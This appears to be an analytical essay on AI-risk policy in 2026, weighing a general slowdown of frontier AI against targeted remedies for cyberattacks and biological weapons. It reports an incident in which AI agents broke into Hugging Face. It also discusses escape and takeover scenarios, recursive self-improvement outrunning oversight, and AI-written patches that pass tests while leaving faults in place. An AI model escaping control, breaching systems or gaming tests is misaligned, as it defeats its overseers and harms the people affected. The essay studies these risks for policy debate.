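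Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would soon build whatever one company refused to build, and authoritarian countries would carry on if all the democracies stopped. He thought a "slight moderation" was possible if democracies kept advanced chips from China. That would give them a lead of a few years, and they could use part of it to build AI more carefully.

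The risks in the table are less separate than they look. Amodei offers almost no defence against indirect effects except AI that people can trust, so preventing them depends on first dealing with autonomy and the seizure of power. He also notes that AI companies train their models in similar ways, so the same fault could appear in many models at once. He uses this to argue against relying on well-behaved AI systems to restrain the others, but such a fault could also be a common cause of several risks. And he warns that some remedies conflict, since an authoritarian rival can catch up while a democracy takes time to make AI safe.

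### June: policy by area

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, still divided the subject into five areas: public safety, the economy, scientific innovation, civil liberties and geopolitics. He now thought transparency was not enough, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could endanger computer security. He compared such models to aircraft and wanted governments to be able to block the release of any that failed safety tests. Anthropic published a bill for this, with tests for four named risks, and separately published a policy framework for job losses.

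Because Amodei treats the areas separately, he can ask for more regulation in one and less in another. A new medicine typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to produce far more candidate drugs than regulators can handle. He suggests that regulators accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. Someone who considered only "AI risk" as a whole could easily miss that a rule meant to make AI safer might also delay a cure.

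Yet the June essay also contains evidence against relying on lists. One of the four risks it names is automated AI research, which Amodei includes because it could speed up the other three. That makes it more a cause of harm than a separate kind of harm. In a footnote, he writes that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of requirements under its voluntary safety framework, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest sources of risk were not on the list. The 95% figure seems illustrative, but he writes that Anthropic ran into this problem several times.

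This supports the worry that nobody can complete the list of risks, and it comes from a company with more practice than most at making such lists. In June, Amodei himself drew the milder conclusion that lists should be easy to change. Changing them is easier for a company than for a legislature.

### September: slow the whole frontier

By September, Amodei had decided that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

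One of Amodei's concerns was that AI had begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models, which then help build the one after. He writes that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. The damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also refused to treat the break-in as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

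The reasons reinforce each other. If models improve slowly, developers can find and correct a fault in one before the next is much more dangerous. They have less time if each model quickly helps to build a better one, and the faulty model may be helping to build its successor. Fortune (2026) reported in July that this interaction between self-improvement and misalignment was a central concern of researchers inside the AI companies.

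The evidence on the speed of AI progress was disputable when Anthropic first gave its warning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a typical Anthropic engineer in the second quarter of 2026 produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code. But more code does not necessarily mean better models. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objects that such figures show only that the technology is helpful. Better evidence came in November, when METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is a large effect, but it falls far short of AI building its successors alone.

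Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as METR's staff, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.
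- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Embedded evaluators make it possible to verify a promise to slow down, but they do not slow development themselves. They would be just as useful to someone who wanted every company to take basic precautions but did not want a slowdown.

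### Why September 2026 and not 2023?

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks the pause made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

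Of the five risks Amodei described in January, the proposal mostly concerns autonomy. He wants to use the time to advance alignment, and both of his reasons for slowing down are about AI systems that people may be unable to control. He also wants more time for public debate, which could help with any of the five risks. Slower development would plausibly help with job losses too, since in June he had listed slowing those losses as one of the most useful things policy could do. It would also give companies more time to strengthen their safeguards against biological misuse. However, a slowdown could increase the risk of a seizure of power if only the democracies took part.

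Amodei had left some room for this change of mind in January, when he wrote that much stronger action might become justified if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The July incident was evidence of that kind. But his January case against slowing down depended on the claim that authoritarian countries would carry on regardless, not on a lack of evidence. A break-in by an American company's agents does not affect that claim, so his case for a general remedy needs a separate answer about China.

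### The first delays

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit is the most specific of these. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency extend the period. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

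Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it. Amodei said the company had moved staff to security and monitoring and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

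So the delay reduced risk by giving people time for targeted work. Repairing a security flaw makes theft less likely, and better alignment makes loss of control less likely, but six weeks without such work would have done neither. The choice between general and targeted remedies is therefore less stark than it appears, because the value of a slowdown depends largely on which targeted remedies people complete during it.

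### People who would stop altogether

Some people have held the single-problem view for much longer, and on different grounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can reliably choose what goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals that leave no place for people, and it would be able to achieve them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again. They therefore want an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence.

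On this view, a single failure to control a superintelligence would kill everyone, and then it would not matter how well a country had insured its workers or screened its DNA orders. If that is right, control has to come first. Control may still not be enough, because people could use a superintelligence they control to build a weapon or a dictatorship. Amodei considers that possibility in his January essay, where he supposes that people have solved the autonomy problem and goes on to the other four risks.

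Amodei doesn't accept that AI will inevitably seek power. In January he called this claim a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. He thinks models are psychologically messier than the argument assumes, and that misalignment is a real danger but first principles don't show that it's even probable. He and Yudkowsky both want slower development, but Amodei expects the extra time to make AI safe enough for development to continue, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone is close to knowing how to make it safe.

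In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is narrower than a halt to AI. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties as well as extinction, so signatories could support the same ban for different reasons.

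The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 asks for still less. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but does not yet call for a slowdown. A sentence that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog describes the ability to slow down as "the option to buy time". According to the AI Daily Brief's summary, the letter argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and Mowshowitz lists Amodei among the signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

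People who want AI development to stop immediately find Amodei's proposals far too weak. Häggström had earlier compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He calculates that if AI needed six more generations to pass beyond human control, six such waits would add only 84 days. The gain could be smaller, since this assumes that the company makes no progress while it waits. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop on its own, whatever its competitors do.

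### A comparison in numbers

A small calculation helps to show when a general remedy beats targeted ones. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose four independent hazards each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and people know about only three of them. The chance of avoiding all four catastrophes is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, which leaves a 7.8% chance of at least one.

A targeted remedy that cuts one known hazard by 80%, from 2% to 0.4%, lowers the total to about 6.3%. A general remedy that cuts all four hazards by only a quarter lowers it to about 5.9%, partly because it also works on the fourth hazard, which nobody has thought of. But if a government adopts targeted remedies that cut all three known hazards by 80%, the total falls to about 3.2%, and a general remedy would have to cut every hazard by about 60% to do as well. Targeted remedies can't bring the total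 below 2%, however good they are, because none of them acts on the fourth hazard.

Now suppose that all four catastrophes had one cause, an AI agent escaping human control, and that the chance of an escape is 8%. The escaped agent tries four routes to catastrophe, each of which works half the time. All four fail in only one of sixteen escapes, so the chance of catastrophe is 7.5%. If defenders cut the success rate of one route by 80%, from 50% to 10%, the total only falls to 7.1%, because the agent still has the other three.

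| Measure | Four independent hazards | One cause with four routes |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Cut one known hazard or route by 80% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Cut all four hazards, or the cause, by a quarter | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Cut the three known hazards or routes by 80% | 3.2% | 5.1% |

Cutting the chance of an escape by 80% would bring the total down to 1.5%, much lower than anything else in that column. If the agent were so capable that any undefended route was sure to work, even perfect defences on all three known routes would achieve nothing, because the fourth would still be open and the total would be 8%. Yudkowsky and Soares have such an agent in mind. For an agent that often fails, blocking the three known routes still does slightly better than cutting the cause by a quarter.

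The example counts all catastrophes as equally bad, although people could recover from some and not from others. It ignores the drawbacks of the remedies and assumes that the remedies don't interfere with one another, but a slowdown that reduced the danger of escape might help an authoritarian state take the lead. It also assumes that a slowdown makes a hazard smaller, but a hazard that arrives a year later with the same 2% chance is no smaller unless someone has used the year to prepare.

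The result depends most on the 80% and one-quarter figures, and nobody has measured how much either kind of remedy would achieve. Real hazards also don't fit neatly into one column. A criminal who uses AI to design a pathogen can do so without any agent escaping, while a rogue agent might well try several kinds of attack.

### Would China simply carry on?

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world may end up with equally dangerous AI under an authoritarian government. Amodei himself considered this argument decisive in January.

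Amodei now replies that democracies have some time to spare and can gain more. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument as saying that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, chiefly by restricting chips. Amodei also wants the two governments to cooperate on safety, and welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting incidents. He described the same "slight moderation" in January, but with less urgency.

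The reply works for a slowdown shorter than the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that such a short slowdown would be enough. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and that the lead is much shorter than that. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to keep racing anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

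That is a more consistent plan for someone who thinks the danger is extreme, but it gives up part of the lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes a related criticism of Amodei's June essay, in which he proposed that democracies form a coalition and gradually draw in other countries. The institute argues that if the risks are as large as he thinks, rules for AI can't stop at the coalition's borders, and it suggests giving the United Nations a role in checking the most dangerous systems. Targeted remedies are less exposed to this problem, because a country that repairs its own power grid is safer whether or not others do the same.

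### Lost benefits and lost defences

Slowing AI also delays the good it could do. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as he believes, many people would die because of a one-year delay. He replies that progress will still seem fast, and that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, not halting their training. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, so people who think the chance is tiny will reasonably oppose it.

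A slowdown could also deprive defenders of useful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about software flaws, and Amodei agrees that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that someone builds carelessly or uses maliciously. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research on improving later models, so the company could still let security engineers use the new model during the wait. But The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which keeps them from most defenders. A wait limited to self-improvement research therefore hinders defenders less than a broad delay, while still addressing what Amodei sees as the main reason AI is advancing so quickly.

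### What is the time for?

Amodei's question about the 2023 pause also applies to his own proposal. Fortune called the July letter's language "slightly vague", and the phrase "time to address emerging risks" could mean many things.

Amodei proposes alignment research on current models, with outside evaluators to confirm that a company has taken adequate time. That is more definite than anything proposed in 2023, but people can disagree about how much time is adequate. Amodei mentions a year or two. Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

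Some people in AI safety have the opposite worry, that alignment research needs more capable models to study, so a slowdown would hold back safety too. Amodei's claim that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight is a fair reply for a slowdown of a year or two, but it is less convincing for one that lasts a decade, since the most dangerous behaviour may only appear in models that don't exist yet. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but rejects the idea that safety researchers should campaign for it and do little else. It says that learning how to make AI systems safe is still well worth doing, even for someone who expects alignment to be hard.

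A slowdown also needs a condition for ending it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. This at least ties the end to what developers have achieved rather than to a date. But alignment standards would not show whether governments had prepared for job losses or biological attacks. If the slowdown is also meant to allow time for those preparations, someone has to set a separate condition for each.

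### Anthropic's commercial interest

Amodei's company sells frontier AI, which makes some people doubt his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. The IPO took place in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay on pacing. Scientific American reports a related suspicion, that Anthropic's warnings draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, which a cynic could read as a plan to keep the leading companies ahead.

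A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, and some evidence suggests that others find it persuasive. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed about the need for pacing and would also bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, though it too might gain from rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. The July letter is better evidence, since its signatories acted as individuals and many of them could lose money if their employers slowed down. Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantage, since Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

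Amodei's interest matters most for how far Anthropic will go alone. He thinks 60 to 90 days is a reasonable wait but has adopted 14 days, because Anthropic would lose ground if it waited longer and its competitors didn't. That is a good reason to pass a law rather than trust companies to pace themselves. Karpf makes the same point about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to those supervisors because a government can impose serious penalties, but METR has no such power over Anthropic.

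## Offensive cyber capability: finding and fixing software flaws

Cyberattack is the AI hazard that people most often say has its own remedy. When an attacker enters a hospital's computers through a flaw in a program, someone can repair the flaw. A government can pay for repairs without first deciding how dangerous AI is in general. AI companies and software makers tried this remedy on a large scale in 2026, but they found far more flaws than they repaired.

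### From a flaw to a break-in

Before an attacker can use a flaw to cause harm, someone has to discover it and the attacker has to build a working exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner would not allow. If a defender discovers the flaw first, they report it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and publish a patch that corrects the code. The patch protects only the computers whose owners install it.

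Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, by convention, whoever finds a software flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. The delay gives people time to install the patch, but it works well only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws the most. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Both attackers and defenders can use this skill.

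AI also helps attackers build exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company has seen with an exploit that AI probably helped develop for a previously unknown flaw. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack in time. So far, though, attackers seem to gain more from flaws that are already public. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study published patches and announcements than to look for new flaws. In one case, an AI agent built by a security company found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more groups had joined.

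So publishing a flaw warns the owners of vulnerable computers and also tells attackers where to look. The owners have less time to respond than they used to. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, using figures from the security company VulnCheck, that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

### A head start for defenders

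In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The FFmpeg flaw was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

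Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days, and partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members.

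The idea was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good model. In about a month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* against generalising from Mozilla's experience, because Mozilla had Mythos before attackers had anything similar. The warning is fair for organisations without early access. Mozilla's experience is also the best evidence for the limited release, since a head start evidently helps an organisation that can repair its own code quickly.

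Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the safeguards that block hacking requests. In October it expanded the program to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. OpenAI has a similar scheme. Both resemble the monitoring of sensitive capabilities that Stout recommended.

These schemes work only while the capability is scarce. Rescorla notes that people have already demonstrated similar abilities with open-weight models, which have no effective safeguards. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, went further and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. There is good evidence against this, including Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's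 simulated multistep attacks. But even if Mythos is the best model, attackers may not need it, in which case holding it back protects people less than its test results suggest.

### What happened to 38,000 findings

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software for flaws. The counts below come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and run to 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
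| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The number falls most sharply at the two steps that depend on human work, review and patching. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings, and maintainers had patched about an eighth of those they received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some of these may be false alarms. The figure of 629 counts patches that maintainers have published and doesn't measure how many people have installed them.

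VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Patrick Garrity, 2026) gives a lower figure of 217 repairs, based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Garrity also counted another 4,866 flaws that had been reported to maintainers but that the ledger did not mark as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On that count, maintainers had repaired only about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

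According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of safety, because a patch protects users whether or not anyone updated the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that neither count includes repairs Glasswing's partners make to their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data about flaws. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because it sells the model.

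Some of the findings don't need a patch. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, although that figure covers only the findings that the outside firms had checked.

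The ledger also shows how hard it is to keep a flaw secret. It listed two findings as duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 by November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waited, the more likely someone else was to find the flaw, whether another defender or an attacker. In June, VulnCheck had asked how many of the waiting flaws attackers would exploit before Anthropic reported them. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. This is reassuring about those flaws, but not about the thousands that Anthropic had yet to report.

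### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

Security specialists record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, and each entry is called a CVE. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, while the website CVE.ICU counted 97,664 a day later. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks using AI to search for flaws accounts for most of what his company is seeing.

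The total measures how many flaws people have found and published, not how many exist. Many of these flaws had been in old code for years, so a rise can be good news if somebody repairs them. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence unit of the network company Cisco, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through that code, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

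Attackers are known to have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, or 1,363. VulnCheck says this share has stayed stable, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too. Other organisations' lists show smaller increases. According to Talos, published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. None of these figures measures damage, and one flaw in a hospital's systems could do more harm than many others combined.

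The low share makes the task easier for defenders, who don't have to repair 100,000 flaws at once. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends choosing which flaws to fix first by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the system and the effect on the business, rather than by severity scores alone. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to use a similar method, which considers whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether an attack can run automatically and how much control it gives an attacker. In the worst case, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in.

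A list of flaws based on past attacks is a targeted remedy because it directs work to the few flaws that matter most. But it relies on attackers continuing to ignore the rest. If AI makes exploits much easier to build, attackers may start using flaws they now leave alone, and the list would be a poorer guide to what to fix.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

Large companies can fix many flaws in code they control. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any full year before 2026. According to Talos, Microsoft averaged about 100 a month before June. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many. Attackers were exploiting only one of the October flaws when the patches came out.

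But Microsoft's figure counts patches it has issued, and its customers still have to install them. Companies often test each update first, in case it stops other software from working. Security experts told Krebs that such large batches put extra strain on the people who do this testing. So Microsoft's faster repairs have moved part of the delay to its customers.

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports so that they would have time to write patches. By contrast, businesses that used an Anthropic tool to check their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says businesses patched faster largely because they can change their own code without waiting for a volunteer.

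AI can also help write patches, but a patch is harder to get right than an exploit because it has to block every way of using the flaw, not just one, without breaking anything else. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. They varied the instructions and the accuracy of the information the models received, and counted a patch as successful only if it blocked all known exploits and caused no unwanted changes. Few patches succeeded. The models often fixed only part of the problem or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

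Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and later models may do better. Still, the result suggests that skilled engineers will have to check AI-written patches for some time, and there are not enough of those engineers.

A rule about models does not ease this shortage. A government could have licensed Mythos, delayed it or required it to refuse certain requests, and the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD would still have been there. Rescorla thinks governments could do more by identifying the most important systems and paying for work on them. His priorities are critical services, such as hospitals, power and water, and widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. Glasswing included $4 million in donations to groups that support such software, far less than its $100 million in credits for using the model.

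### Replacing old code

Programmers can also remove many flaws without finding them one by one. Many serious flaws arise because the older programming languages C and C++ let a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. People have long known this, but rewriting a large program used to take so much work that it was rarely practical.

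AI is changing that. In 2026, the software project Bun used Anthropic's Fable model to move its code from the language Zig to Rust in less than two weeks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme to automate translation from C to Rust.

Rescorla thinks rewriting old code with AI may be better than searching it for flaws, because attackers have similar tools and may find the same flaws before a patch is ready. But he doubts that people can carefully review so much new AI-written code, and there are fewer examples of moving programs from C or C++. A rewrite could therefore remove a familiar kind of flaw but introduce unfamiliar ones. Starting with small components that handle untrusted data would be safer, because rewriting them is easier to check and removes more of the danger.

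This remedy depends on capable AI. Someone who considered only the danger of AI-run cyberattacks might want to hold such models back, but doing so would also make it harder to replace the code that the attacks exploit.

### The Binance theft

Repairing flaws is only part of computer security, as the largest theft of the autumn showed. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

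The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in an interview with The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. Sham interviews exploit people's trust rather than a flaw in software. If Segal is right, keeping the most capable models away from the attackers would have made little difference.

Guarding against the hijacked tool requires a newer precaution, AI control, which Rescorla in effect describes as the best current practice. For example, an exchange could require a person to approve large transfers.

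One theft can't show what most AI-assisted attacks will be like. Attackers who can trick an employee have little reason to use a rare software flaw, so their current methods may understate what they could do if the easier routes were closed. Still, the theft is evidence that a very large loss doesn't require a very capable model.

### Why developers can't simply remove the skill

If developers built models that couldn't find flaws, defenders couldn't use them to find flaws either, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. An engineer who wants to repair a program and a thief who wants to break into it can give a model the same code and the same request. Vetting users before giving them access partly solves this problem.

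The skill is also hard to separate from programming in general. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cybersecurity ability to its skill in coding and reasoning, so removing that ability would probably make the model worse at both. For biological weapons, developers can try to leave the most dangerous material out of a model's training data. That is less promising for cybersecurity because a model can learn how programs fail from the same ordinary code it needs to learn how they work.

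Defenders are also worse off when a government blocks access to a model, because attackers who use other models can carry on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a later version, Mythos 5, was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

### Does the backlog justify a slower release?

The best reply is that targeted remedies, even if right in principle, may be too slow. If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, each more capable model adds to the backlog of known flaws and gives attackers better tools to exploit them. Someone worried only about cybersecurity, and not about misalignment, could then reasonably want new models to arrive more slowly.

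Some on the separate-risks side support this. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset the balance between attack and defence, and saw enough evidence to call for urgent action. Rescorla is more definite and thinks the balance already favours attackers, perhaps for some time. But in July a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was so far helping people to find flaws more than to exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

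These views are compatible if defenders are finding more flaws but not yet benefiting from the discoveries. Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually, because developers will catch mistakes before release. It also warns of a risky period before then, while people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly. The case for delay is about getting through that period.

The Glasswing figures give a rough idea of how much a delay could achieve. Suppose maintainers produced all 629 patches in the seven months after the project began, or about 90 a month. At that rate, they would need more than four years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. That is probably too pessimistic, since many of the reports are recent and some describe flaws that don't need a patch. But at 90 a month, a six-week delay would allow time for only about 125 more patches. Doubling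 the number of people who write and check patches would add about that many every six weeks.

So the best use of a delay would be to increase the capacity for repair. It also matters whether the delay applies to a model's release or its training. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to defenders, which slowed its general release without slowing its development. That is still a restriction on a model, and it came from an analysis of cyber risk alone. Amodei's broader proposal would delay the training of such models, which would keep them from defenders too.

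A staged release helps defenders only until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. If that takes only months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate for hostile states, and defenders need years to secure the most important systems, the head start is too short. Slowing all frontier AI development could lengthen it if the developers who are behind also slow down.

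## Biological weapons: screening DNA orders and filtering training data

Biological weapons are probably the strongest case for a remedy outside the AI system, because a biological attack, unlike a cyberattack, can't take place entirely on computers. Someone has to obtain material and work with it in a laboratory, which takes equipment and practical skill as well as advice. At each step, defenders have a chance to notice or refuse the attacker, whichever AI model the attacker used.

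Biological attacks are also harder to recover from than cyberattacks. A company can install a patch within days of an attack, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. A defence that stops most attempts may therefore be good enough against hackers but not against people trying to start a pandemic.

### What DNA suppliers check

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that synthesize it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe synthesis as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material, and report that researchers still consider it the main place to intercept misuse.

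A DNA supplier that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the buyer. According to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, most systems compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under British and American guidance, suppliers should also verify each customer's identity, and customers should show a legitimate use for any sequence of concern, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. A vaccine researcher can pass these checks, so screening hinders honest work much less than a model that refuses to discuss viruses does.

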